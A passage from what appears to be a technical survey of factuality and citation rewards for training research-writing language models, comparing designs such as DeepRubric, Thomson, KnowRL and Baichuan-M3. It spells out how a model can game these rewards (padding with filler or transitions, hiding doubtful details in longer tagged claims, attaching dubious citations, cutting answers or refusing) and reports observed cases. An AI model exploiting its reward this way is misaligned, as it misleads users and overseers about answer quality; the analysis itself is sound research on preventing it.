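Here v is the share of valid identifiers, d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the text, and n rises to 1 as the report reaches six different valid sources. The remaining factor, m, is the share of tagged claims that pass a length check. A claim fails if it has fewer than 4 lexical units (roughly words) or fewer than 18 characters. For example, a tag around "in 2014" would fail.

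The length check affects only the format score. A short claim still counts in the average F1 and can receive full credit there. Suppose a report has ten tagged claims with an average F1 of 0.6 and a perfect format score, which gives a citation reward of 0.76. If the writer adds two short tagged claims that are fully supported, the average F1 rises to 0.67, but the format score falls to 0.83 and the reward to 0.73. If the format score is otherwise perfect, adding such claims raises the reward only when the average F1 is below one third, so the check discourages padding in most reports but would not stop a very poor writer from doing it.

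### What untagged text earns

Text outside the tags has no length check. The judge's prompt in DeepRubric says that introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of cited claims need no citation, so each of these scores 1. Suppose again that ten cited claims average 0.6, and the writer adds five such passages. The average becomes

(10 × 0.6 + 5 × 1) / 15 = 0.73

The citations are no better than before. As with full credit for uncheckable statements, this follows from the arithmetic and is not an observed exploit.

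The incentive is also small in DeepRubric. The higher average adds 0.08 to the citation reward, which is a fifth of the total reward, so the total rises by 0.016. Half of the total comes from a list of content requirements, and transitions neither help meet these nor directly lower that part of the reward. However, if the reports in a group are otherwise equal, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a tiny lead into a large advantage.

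The size of the gain also depends on how the system splits untagged text. Zhu and colleagues define text outside the tags as an uncited claim, while the judge's prompt refers to one sentence. Five transition sentences in a row would earn five credits if each counts as a claim, but one if the whole stretch does.

Tags can also cut a sentence in an awkward place. The instructions for DR Tulu include a sample sentence about the growth of renewable energy in 2024, with a tag around "driven primarily by the growth of solar and wind energy". The tagged words leave out what was driven. The untagged half contains the factual claim that renewables expanded rapidly, but has no citation of its own. When DeepRubric's judge checks a cited claim, it receives the question, the tagged words and the source, but not the rest of the report. No earlier step decontextualizes the claim, so the judge would have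 to guess the missing subject from the question.

The most important statements may also end up outside the tags. Shao and colleagues reproduce a DR Tulu report on how a certain gene variant causes disease. Its conclusion, that the variant probably makes nerve cells too excitable, is untagged. The tags after it contain paraphrases of sources, such as that a database lists the variant as pathogenic. A judge could confirm every tagged paraphrase without testing whether the conclusion follows from them. The conclusion gets full credit if the judge treats it as a summary of cited claims, but none if the judge requires a citation. This is only one report, and it doesn't show that the citation reward caused the pattern.

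### Switching the citation reward off and on

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. However, the citation reward was only one part of that training and was active for less than a third of the 4,000 steps.

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its judge calls slowed training dramatically. The finished model made about 36 citations per answer on the same benchmark. If each citation marks one claim and each claim needs two verdicts, an answer needs about 72 verdicts, and the 256 answers scored in a training step would need about 18,000.

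To test the effect of switching off the citation reward, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The version without it had a slightly higher average over four benchmarks (61.2 against 60.6) and did about equally well on the scientific one (86.7 against 86.4), which scores citations as well as content. In the main run, though, citation performance later dropped, so they switched the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. Citation performance apparently held up for several hundred steps without the reward but not for 2,700. Without a parallel run for that later period, it isn't certain that the missing reward caused the drop.

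Shao and colleagues also give an example of reward hacking in which the writer copies retrieved text word for word to maximize citation precision, similar to ALCE's shortcut. They address this outside the citation reward, by having a language model compare the agent's answers during training and add new grading criteria, including penalties for behavior such as this copying.

### Claims extracted from whole paragraphs

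A designer can also have a judge model find the claims and use the paragraph as the boundary. Chen and colleagues did this for Thomson, an August 2026 family of models for legal, tax and news research. They call the reward "factuality", but it is an attribution reward in the sense used here because only cited sources count as evidence.

The judge reads one paragraph at a time. If the paragraph has fewer than a set number of sentences, the system adds neighboring text for context. In a single call, the judge finds the text that makes factual claims, rewrites it to stand alone and splits it into atomic claims. Extraction still takes several calls per report, so the system extracts the claims once and reuses the list for every reward that needs them. One of these rewards penalizes off-topic filler by checking whether each claim is relevant to the question. Sharing the list saves computing time,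 but any claim the judge misses is checked for neither relevance nor evidence.

The system then fetches the documents cited in the claim's own paragraph, and a judge compares the claim with them. Each outcome has a weight, and the reward is the average weight over all claims:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Entailed: the cited evidence supports the claim | 1 |
| Partial: the evidence supports part of it | 0.5 |
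| Uncited: the paragraph has no citations, or none of the evidence supports the claim | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant: the evidence is about something else | 0.05 |
| Contradicting: the evidence conflicts with the claim | 0 |

A claim whose sources are off topic could be labeled either "uncited" or "irrelevant." The two labels have similar weights, so the choice between them hardly matters.

The gap between these low weights and 1 matters much more. Suppose a writer adds a citation to a paragraph that has none. A claim that earned 0.1 without the citation earns 1 if the source supports it and 0.05 if the source is irrelevant. Adding the citation therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of support exceeds about 5% (0.05/0.95). Even if every failure were a contradiction, a chance above 10% would be enough. A writer maximizing this reward would cite something in almost every paragraph, even when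 it is far from sure that the source fits.

Four other rewards limit what it can cite. The validity reward is the share of cited authorities that exist in a database. Chen and colleagues had seen models skip the search tools and answer from memory, and a typical report of this kind contained seven invented web addresses. Another reward checks that a written citation and the link beside it lead to the same document, and a third checks the format. The diversity reward discourages a writer from citing one easy source again and again:

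diversity = number of different sources / Σ√nᵢ, where nᵢ is how often source i is cited

One source cited twice scores 0.71. Two sources, one cited four times and the other once, score 0.67.

Using the paragraph as the boundary suits writers who put their citations at the end of a passage, but the reward then doesn't depend on whether a reader can tell which source supports which sentence. The writer could exploit this by joining a paragraph that has a citation to one that has none, so that the citation counts for the claims in both. This follows from the pairing rule, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

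### Conclusions that no source states

Pairing claims with nearby citations penalizes two ordinary habits of good writing. The first is citing a source only when a claim first appears. Chen and colleagues noticed that models often do this, so the claim counts as unsupported when they repeat it in a later paragraph. Repeating the citation each time would clutter the report and lower the diversity reward. The second habit is synthesis, which combines several sources into a conclusion that none of them states.

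Thomson's reward handles both with a step called claim propagation. For each claim labeled "uncited" or "irrelevant", another judge checks whether it follows from one claim that has already passed or from several combined. If it does, the system relabels it "entailed" and gives it the full weight of 1.

Suppose a report says that a bridge carried 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 and 12,000 in 2019, each with a good source. A later paragraph without citations concludes that traffic tripled. Without propagation, the three claims score

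(1 + 1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.70

The writer could raise the score to 1 by deleting the conclusion. With propagation, the report scores 1 with or without the conclusion, so the reward no longer discourages the writer from drawing it.

A false conclusion gains nothing from this step. If the writer said that traffic had quadrupled, the figures would not imply it, and the claim would keep its weight of 0.1. A reward like DeepRubric's might not distinguish the two conclusions, because its judge decides only whether an untagged sentence needs a citation and could pass both "tripled" and "quadrupled" as summaries of cited claims. Checking whether a conclusion follows from the cited claims takes more computation, but it tests the part of a research report that the writer contributed.

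Propagation also brings back a familiar weakness of claim counting, which is that trivial and repeated claims earn full credit. "The bridge carries vehicles" would earn it because it follows from the traffic figures, and so would every repetition of a verified claim. The relevance reward doesn't help much, because a repeated claim is still on topic. The reward that Chen and colleagues use in the second stage of reinforcement learning might help, because it is based on whether removing each sentence would change the report's advice. During the first stage, the share of claims that passed by propagation shrank slightly, so there is no sign that the writer learned to exploit propagation.

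### How Thomson's claims changed in training

Chen and colleagues tracked the outcomes for the smaller Thomson model during the first stage of reinforcement learning.

| Outcome | Share of claims at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed directly | 47% | 65% |
| Uncited | 13% | about 1% |
| Irrelevant | 19% | 14% |

The share of contradicted claims rose to 9.0% about two fifths of the way through, then fell to 0.2 points below where it began. Partially supported claims also showed no clear trend. With these weights, the changes in the table add about 0.17 to the reward, nearly all of it from directly entailed claims.

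Chen and colleagues say uncited claims nearly disappeared because the model learned to attach citations to paragraphs that had none, which they call an "easily learnable solution". The reward weights fit this explanation, since they make even a doubtful citation worth adding. Most of the drop came in the first half of training. Irrelevant claims fell more slowly, which they take as a sign of real progress on the harder task of choosing a citation that fits the claim.

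But the shares alone can't confirm this. A writer can also reduce the share of uncited claims by deleting them, or by adding easy claims that its sources support. The model was also training on many other rewards, and there was no comparison run without the factuality reward. The share of contradicted claims stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it also means the writer got better at citing support without contradicting its own sources less often.

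Chen and colleagues found some further evidence by testing the finished models with a similar metric that gives no credit for unsupported claims. The table compares each model with its version before the main training.

| Research questions | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Tax | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
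| Journalism | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

According to a note in their list of rewards, only the small model was trained with the factuality and citation rewards, yet the large model improved by about as much. The large model had an extra stage of training, on pairs of outputs ranked partly by the same kind of claim check, so comparing the two models can't show how much the citation rewards helped the small one. The small model's answers to legal questions also became less relevant, with their score falling from 0.98 to 0.86. Padding could cause such a drop, but relevance rose slightly on tax and journalism questions.

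### Partial credit or smaller claims

These designs treat half-supported sentences very differently. Suppose the first two sentences of the Arvik report cite its one source and the opinion at the end cites nothing. The source confirms the opening year and the traffic figure, contradicts the cost, and contains no comparison with other crossings. The table assumes that the judge requires no citation for the opinion, that Thomson's extractor drops it, and that the comparison counts as "uncited".

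| How the claims are paired with the source | Claim scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE, whole sentences | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One tag per sentence, judged "no support" | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| One tag per sentence, judged "partially supported" | 0.67, 0.67, 1 | 0.78 |
| One tag per detail | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.60 |
| Thomson, atomic claims | 1, 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.53 |

The two rows with one tag per sentence differ only in a borderline verdict. Under DeepRubric's prompt, a claim counts as partially supported if the source backs more than half of it. Each of these sentences is half right, so the judge could reasonably choose either label, giving an average of 0.33 or 0.78. With one tag per detail, the judge has four claims to label, and none is borderline.

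Partial credit is also coarse, since a claim that is 60% right and one that is 80% right can both earn 0.67. Under the same prompt, a claim counts as fully supported if the source backs most of its information, so a sentence with nine correct details and one wrong one could earn full credit. Splitting it into ten claims would give 0.9 and show which detail was wrong. But the decomposer's mistakes would then affect the score, and the sentence would get ten times the weight of a sentence with one detail.

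Thomson uses both methods and gives partial credit to claims that are still only half right after splitting. The Arvik traffic figure, which dates from 2019, could be one of these. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable for it, and splitting it further would not settle whether the figure still holds.

When the writer places the tags, it can tag details separately or together, whichever scores higher. A true detail and a false one score 1 and 0 in separate tags, an average of 0.5, but they may score 0.67 in a shared tag. Two true details earn two full credits in separate tags but only one in a shared tag. Based on the formula, we would expect a writer that maximizes this score to tag its safe facts one by one and hide each doubtful one in a longer, mostly true claim. If a judge extracts the claims instead, the writer can influence how details are grouped only through its wording.

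## How claim counts become a factuality reward, and what writers learn from it

A factuality reward depends heavily on which facts the writer chooses to state. The simplest such reward is factual precision, S/T, which a writer can raise by becoming more accurate, but also by saying less or by adding true statements that nobody asked for.

### When one more claim raises the score

Suppose an answer has T claims, S of them supported, so its precision is P = S/T. The writer considers adding a claim that the verifier will accept with probability q. The expected change in precision is

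(S + q)/(T + 1) − S/T = (q − P)/(T + 1)

The extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported, q, is higher than P, the share of existing claims that are supported. If nine of ten claims are supported, adding one with an 80% chance lowers the expected score from 90% to 89%. If only three of ten are supported, adding one with a 40% chance raises it from 30% to 31%. The score therefore discourages accurate writers from including fairly safe facts and encourages inaccurate writers to guess.

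A writer can also delete a claim it identifies as weak, or add one that is certain to pass, with almost no risk.

| Starting answer | Delete one unsupported claim | Add one certain claim | Add ten certain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 = 90% | 9/9 = 100% | 10/11 = 91% | 19/20 = 95% |
| 3/10 = 30% | 3/9 = 33% | 4/11 = 36% | 13/20 = 65% |

For an answer with T claims and precision P, deleting an unsupported claim raises precision by P/(T − 1), and adding a claim certain to be supported raises it by (1 − P)/(T + 1). The gains are equal when P = (T − 1)/(2T), which is just under one half. Above that point, deleting an unsupported claim helps more, so a precise writer gains most by shortening the answer. Below it, adding an easy, true claim helps more. Deleting stops helping once no unsupported claims remain, but an inaccurate writer can keep adding easy, true ones.

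The probability q is the chance that the verifier accepts a claim, not the chance that the claim is true. Suppose a writer is 95% sure of an obscure fact, but a search finds evidence for only 60% of true facts of that kind. Then q is about 57%, and adding the fact lowers the expected score of any answer whose precision is above that. A well-documented, widely known fact has a q close to 100%. Rewarding precision therefore favors facts that are easy to look up, which the reader may already know.

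*Only Say What You Know* derives a rule for when to include a claim, regardless of what else is in the answer. If a correct claim adds u₁ to the score and an incorrect one subtracts u₂, including a claim is worthwhile when its chance of being correct is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). With u₂ three times as large as u₁, the threshold is always 75%. The paper uses this argument to justify labeling a model's reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable, not as a training reward. As a reward, it would no longer discourage an accurate writer from stating a fact that is 80% likely to be right. But the writer could still increase its reward by padding the answer with safe claims, since each would add another u₁.

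### Shorter answers and refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested a nearly pure precision reward. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with several mixtures of rewards. In one run, the only factual term was the average truthfulness of the answer's claims, as estimated by a small model. Smaller terms covered general quality, format and length.

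After training, the model's precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from about 21 to 12, counting at most 32 per answer. On two other benchmarks, the number of supported claims hardly changed, but a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 36.8% of comparisons on one and 15.3% on the other.

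The formula alone would not have predicted the shorter answers, because at a precision of 43.5%, adding a safe claim and cutting a bad one help about equally. The arithmetic shows which edits raise the reward but not which ones a model will find, and the length penalty in this run may have led the model to favor cutting.

A factuality reward can teach a model to refuse, which is the shortest answer it can give. Amatya and colleagues tested a released model trained with KnowRL, a method for short factual questions, on 500 questions. Compared with the model before training, its accuracy excluding refusals rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's correctness reward is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average,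 so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds.

### Adding detail and relevance to precision

Xilun Chen and colleagues designed the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones. In the notation used here, it is

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × w

Here w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. VeriScore supplies S and T.

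The extra 1 in the denominator avoids a division by zero, but it also favors longer answers at the same precision, as Amatya and colleagues point out. A perfect answer with one claim earns 1/2 from this term, and a perfect answer with ten claims earns 10/11. Suppose a writer knows 5 facts with 99% certainty, 10 with 90% and 15 with 70%:

| Claims included | Expected supported claims | S/T | S/(T + 1) |
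|---|---|---|---|
| The safest one | 0.99 | 99% | 0.50 |
| The safest five | 4.95 | 99% | 0.83 |
| The safest 15 | 13.95 | 93% | 0.87 |
| All 30 | 24.45 | 82% | 0.79 |

Plain precision is highest with five claims or fewer, while the smoothed version is highest with 15. Smoothing therefore removes the incentive to write a one-line answer, but it still discourages writers from including the less certain half of what they know.

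The detail term, weighted by λ, lowers the threshold for adding a claim. In an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, a new claim needs a 73% chance of being supported to raise the expected reward if λ is 0. The threshold falls to 72% with λ = 0.01 and to 65% with λ = 0.1.

Neither term depends on the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant. The relevance term is meant to prevent such answers.

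### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 3,000 synthetic prompts, using the most precise of ten sampled responses to each. They then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 more prompts, sampling four answers to each. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

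| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
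| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

After training with precision alone, the model stated more supported facts than before and less than half as many unsupported ones, but its win rate with the judge fell. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures and lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A designer who tracked only the claim counts would have chosen this combined reward, even though it had the lowest win rate of the five.

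The relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. Chen and colleagues therefore used precision and relevance, without the detail term, for their main model.

The detail term's contribution is harder to judge. With λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, compared with about 0.05 from the higher precision. The number of supported claims also rose when the relevance term was present, so the detail term probably had some effect. But the ablation gives one result per setting, so part of the difference could be variation between runs.

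Chen and colleagues also tried DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. They chose the pairs by precision, with a limit on length differences, so the fairest comparison is with the precision-only GRPO run, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Most of the main model's advantage in win rate over DPO seems to come from the relevance term, not from training online.

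VeriScore gives credit for true but irrelevant claims in both the reward and the evaluation, so the win rate is the only measure in the table that could reveal padding. Chen and colleagues list their lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods for training more factual models, including this one. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on two sets of short questions, one of 495 biography prompts and one of 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact.

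For Chen and colleagues' method, the published gains mostly disappeared:

| Measure | Published result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

This doesn't refute the original result, because the reproduction ran for only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. It also trained a small adapter (a set of added weights) instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once on the common 8-billion-parameter model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues say that the run tests a tenth of the budget rather than the method.

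The first run also left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run with the term gave much the same results, so it had no measurable benefit at this budget.

None of the five methods was clearly better than the untrained model on the common benchmark. One trained model, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies (37.4%), but its answers averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. It had already learned to answer this briefly from the short target answers in its supervised stage, not from its reward.

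Two results from the original setups are more favorable to claim-based training. The released FactAlign model, trained with a signal based on F1@100, raised precision from 67.5% to 73.0% with almost the same number of claims as its base model. FLAME, which ranks answers by S/T, also improved factuality, but a judge preferred its answers to a conventionally trained model's in only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%. The cause of that gap is uncertain because Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and used a newer judge.

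### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues found "filler claims", supported claims that don't address the prompt, in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from the first run wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. A biography with 10 of 25 claims supported, about average for the model, would score 10/26, or 0.38.

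The relevance term, with μ = 0.1, is too small to correct this. Adding five filler claims to that average biography raises the precision term to 15/31, a gain of 0.10, which is as much as the answer could gain by winning the relevance comparison. In a more accurate answer, with 30 of 40 claims supported, the same gain takes about 24 filler claims, so a fixed relevance bonus discourages filler least when the answer is least accurate.

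Amatya and colleagues conclude that the model exploited the reward. Their data shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training made the model add more of it. Each method that writes long answers put filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, and 36% is at the bottom of that range. The untrained model also padded its answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for the trained one. On Alpaca-Fact, precision fell by 12.7 points for the untrained model and 15.3 for the trained one. The reward barely rose, so this run could hardly have taught the model much. The ablation by Chen and colleagues is better evidence that a writer learns to pad.

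Filtering for relevance lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, but these drops are an upper bound because a human audit of 300 claims found that the filter often removed relevant ones. The audit sampled equal numbers of claims from each combination of factual verdict and relevance label, so errors on rarer combinations were likely to show up. The two annotators agreed on relevance for 84% of claims, which suggests that some cases are debatable even for people.

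VeriScore's claim lists often differ between runs, which makes small amounts of filler harder to penalize. With only four answers per prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' training, extracting a few extra claims can change which answer ranks highest.

### Retraining on other models

*Only Say What You Know* further tests Chen and colleagues' reward. The researchers retrained several models with this reward, and with the all-or-nothing reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, as baselines for their own method. The table shows the average F1@K over five benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

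| Model | Before training | Precision, detail and relevance | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B improved by more than six points with either reward. Chen and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues both used a model from this family, so the small training budget is a plausible reason for the weak reproduction. The two smaller Qwen3 models did not improve, which suggests that the result depends on the starting model. But F1@K gives credit for filler, so the table can't show how much of Llama's gain was useful to a reader.

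### Giving less weight to repeated statements

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes two ways a model can exploit a penalty based on the share of unsupported claims. It can dilute its errors with many correct but low-value statements, or become overly cautious and shorten its answers. The Baichuan-M3 team changed the reward to address both.

To prevent dilution, the system groups claims that have similar meanings and keeps one representative per group. It then gives each representative c a weight w(c), which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The factuality part of the reward is

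factuality penalty = −(total weight of refuted or uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

Suppose an answer has ten equally weighted claims and two are unsupported, giving a penalty of −0.20. Without grouping, adding ten paraphrases of a true claim would cut the penalty to −0.10. Grouping removes the paraphrases and keeps it at −0.20, as long as the grouping is accurate. Two claims that differ only in a drug's dose may look similar enough to merge, even if one is true and the other dangerous.

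Grouping does not prevent dilution by varied filler, because ten different true statements form ten groups and still cut the penalty to −0.10. The weights are supposed to focus the penalty on core medical statements, but they are based on how closely a claim matches the answer, not the question. A filler claim from a short sentence will match that sentence closely and get a high weight, while a wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence may match less closely and get a lower one. If the original claims had weights of 0.7 and the filler 0.95, the penalty would shrink to −0.08, so the weights would make dilution slightly easier. The Core filter described earlier avoids part of this problem by dropping obvious statements.

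*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) removes trivially true statements with a simpler test that checks each sentence against the question alone. If the question is "Who is Leon Wildes?", the test would probably remove "Leon Wildes is a person" because the question already implies it. It would keep facts about immigration law, which the question doesn't imply.

To prevent excessive caution, Baichuan-M3 applies the factuality penalty only to answers that already do well on a list of medical grading criteria. The total reward is

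reward = task score + g × factuality penalty

The factor g rises from almost 0 at a task score of 0.75 to almost 1 at 0.95. A weak answer can therefore improve without a penalty for its errors. The table shows the total reward at different task scores, calculated from the published settings.

| Task score | Share of penalty applied (g) | Reward with 5% unsupported | Reward with 20% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
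| 0.75 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

When unsupported claims carry 20% of the weight, an answer earns less reward at a task score of 0.90 than at 0.80. A model that can't fix its errors would therefore gain by keeping its answers mediocre. At the steepest point of the curve, raising the task score lowers the reward whenever unsupported claims carry more than 8% of the weight.

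The scheme seems to have worked reasonably well. Compared with a version trained without it, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. But this comparison turns the whole scheme on or off, so it doesn't show how much grouping or weighting contributed. Both rates are also shares of all claims, so they would fall if the model padded its answers.

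### A checklist of expected facts

Scoring answers against a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain rewards the writer for including those facts and gives filler no credit for completeness. Li and colleagues build the checklist from facts the base model can already produce. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims, and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims, after removing duplicates and minor points.

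During training, a model labels each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward combines three scores:

- **Recall:** the share of all items that the answer states consistently.
- **Precision:** the consistent items as a share of consistent and contradicted ones.
- **Truthfulness:** the average estimated truthfulness of all the answer's claims, including those not on the list.

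The best mixture tested weighted the first two at 1/4 each and truthfulness at 1/2. On LongWiki, it raised precision from 43.5% to 55.2%, while recall went from 66.1% to 68.1%. With no weight on truthfulness, precision fell slightly to 42.4%. Combining the checklist with truthfulness thus prevented both the loss of detail seen with truthfulness alone and the errors that came with covering more facts.

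The method needs no web searches during training. When Li and colleagues ran the checks in parallel, scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with almost 11 for VeriScore. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but both can be reused for later runs.

Filler still raises the reward through the truthfulness score. Suppose an answer has 20 claims with an average truthfulness of 0.70, and the checklist has 30 items. Ten filler claims with a truthfulness of 0.95 would raise the average to 0.78 and the total reward by 0.04. Covering one more checklist item adds about 0.008 through recall, so the filler adds as much as covering five more items. The terms for length and general quality may offset this gain, but the factual part of the reward doesn't.

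The advantage over a simple count of claims is also modest. Starting from a fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues compared three rewards:

| Reward | LongWiki F1@32 | LongFact F1@64 | Factory F1@64 | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 | 79.3% | 66.5% |

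Most of the improvement came from adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward. The checklist did better on LongWiki and had higher win rates, but F1 scores on the other two benchmarks were almost equal.

A checklist built from the base model also can't contain facts the model doesn't know. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to honestly express what it already knows. This would be a serious gap for a research agent, since a new fact found in a source would add nothing to the recall reward. Li and colleagues suggest adding retrieved or human-written facts to the list.

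Rewards that count only how many listed criteria an answer meets have the opposite weakness of not penalizing unnecessary material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this with Fork, a method that adds a precision term requiring each unit of the answer to be necessary and factually correct. Fork bases necessity on the criteria, so a useful fact missing from them could count as unnecessary.

### One verdict for the whole answer

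The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Tong Chen and colleagues, depends only on whether a verifier finds a contradiction, not on claim counts. The verifier reads the whole answer and eight retrieved passages in a single pass, without splitting the answer into claims. This made training two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

Padding an answer can't raise this reward. If an answer would pass with probability A, adding a claim with an independent chance r of being contradicted changes that probability to A × (1 − r). A safe filler claim leaves the expected reward unchanged, and any risky claim lowers it. The reward also uses no decomposer, so the writer has no decomposer biases to learn.

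The published results fit this argument. With Qwen3-4B, the all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of incorrect claims by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for the VeriScore reward. With Qwen3-8B, the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% under the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% under VeriScore. The trained models also kept nearly the same number of correct claims. However, *Only Say What You Know* found no consistent lead for the all-or-nothing reward over the claim-based one in its retraining, though it compared them using F1@K, which does not measure relevance.

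The reward gives no reason to include a fact, since leaving it out is always at least as safe. The penalty for drifting from the original model therefore has to preserve the detail, and when it was too weak, the answers became very short, as described earlier. The reward also gives no partial credit.

Evidence coverage is another weak point. The verifier receives eight passages for the whole answer, while the VeriScore reward in the same study retrieved four shorter passages for each claim. In a report with 40 claims, many may have no matching passage, and the reward treats those claims as correct. The researchers also collected the evidence in advance, using a search based on a reference answer, so it is least likely to cover invented details or digressions.

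### The same edits under six rewards

A final invented example shows how the rewards respond to cutting and padding. An answer has 20 claims. The evidence supports 12 of them and contradicts at least one of the other eight. The writer can cut the answer to its five safest claims, all supported, or add ten paraphrases of a true claim, or add ten different filler claims.

For the relevance bonus, suppose only the original answer beats the reference. The checklist has 24 items, including the 12 supported claims. None of the other claims contradicts the checklist. The truthfulness model scores supported claims 1 and unsupported claims 0. All weights in the grouped penalty are equal.

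| Reward | Original | Cut to five claims | Ten paraphrases added | Ten filler claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/T | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| S/(T + 1) with relevance bonus of 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Baichuan-M3's grouped penalty | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

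None of the six rewards discourages both cutting and padding. Only F1@20 penalizes cutting, and only the all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for varied filler. Grouping prevents padding with paraphrases but not with varied filler.

A real writer may be unable to identify which five of its claims are safe, and other parts of a reward can discourage it from cutting the rest. Cutting claims raises the checklist reward in this example, but the model Li and colleagues trained did not lose recall on LongWiki.
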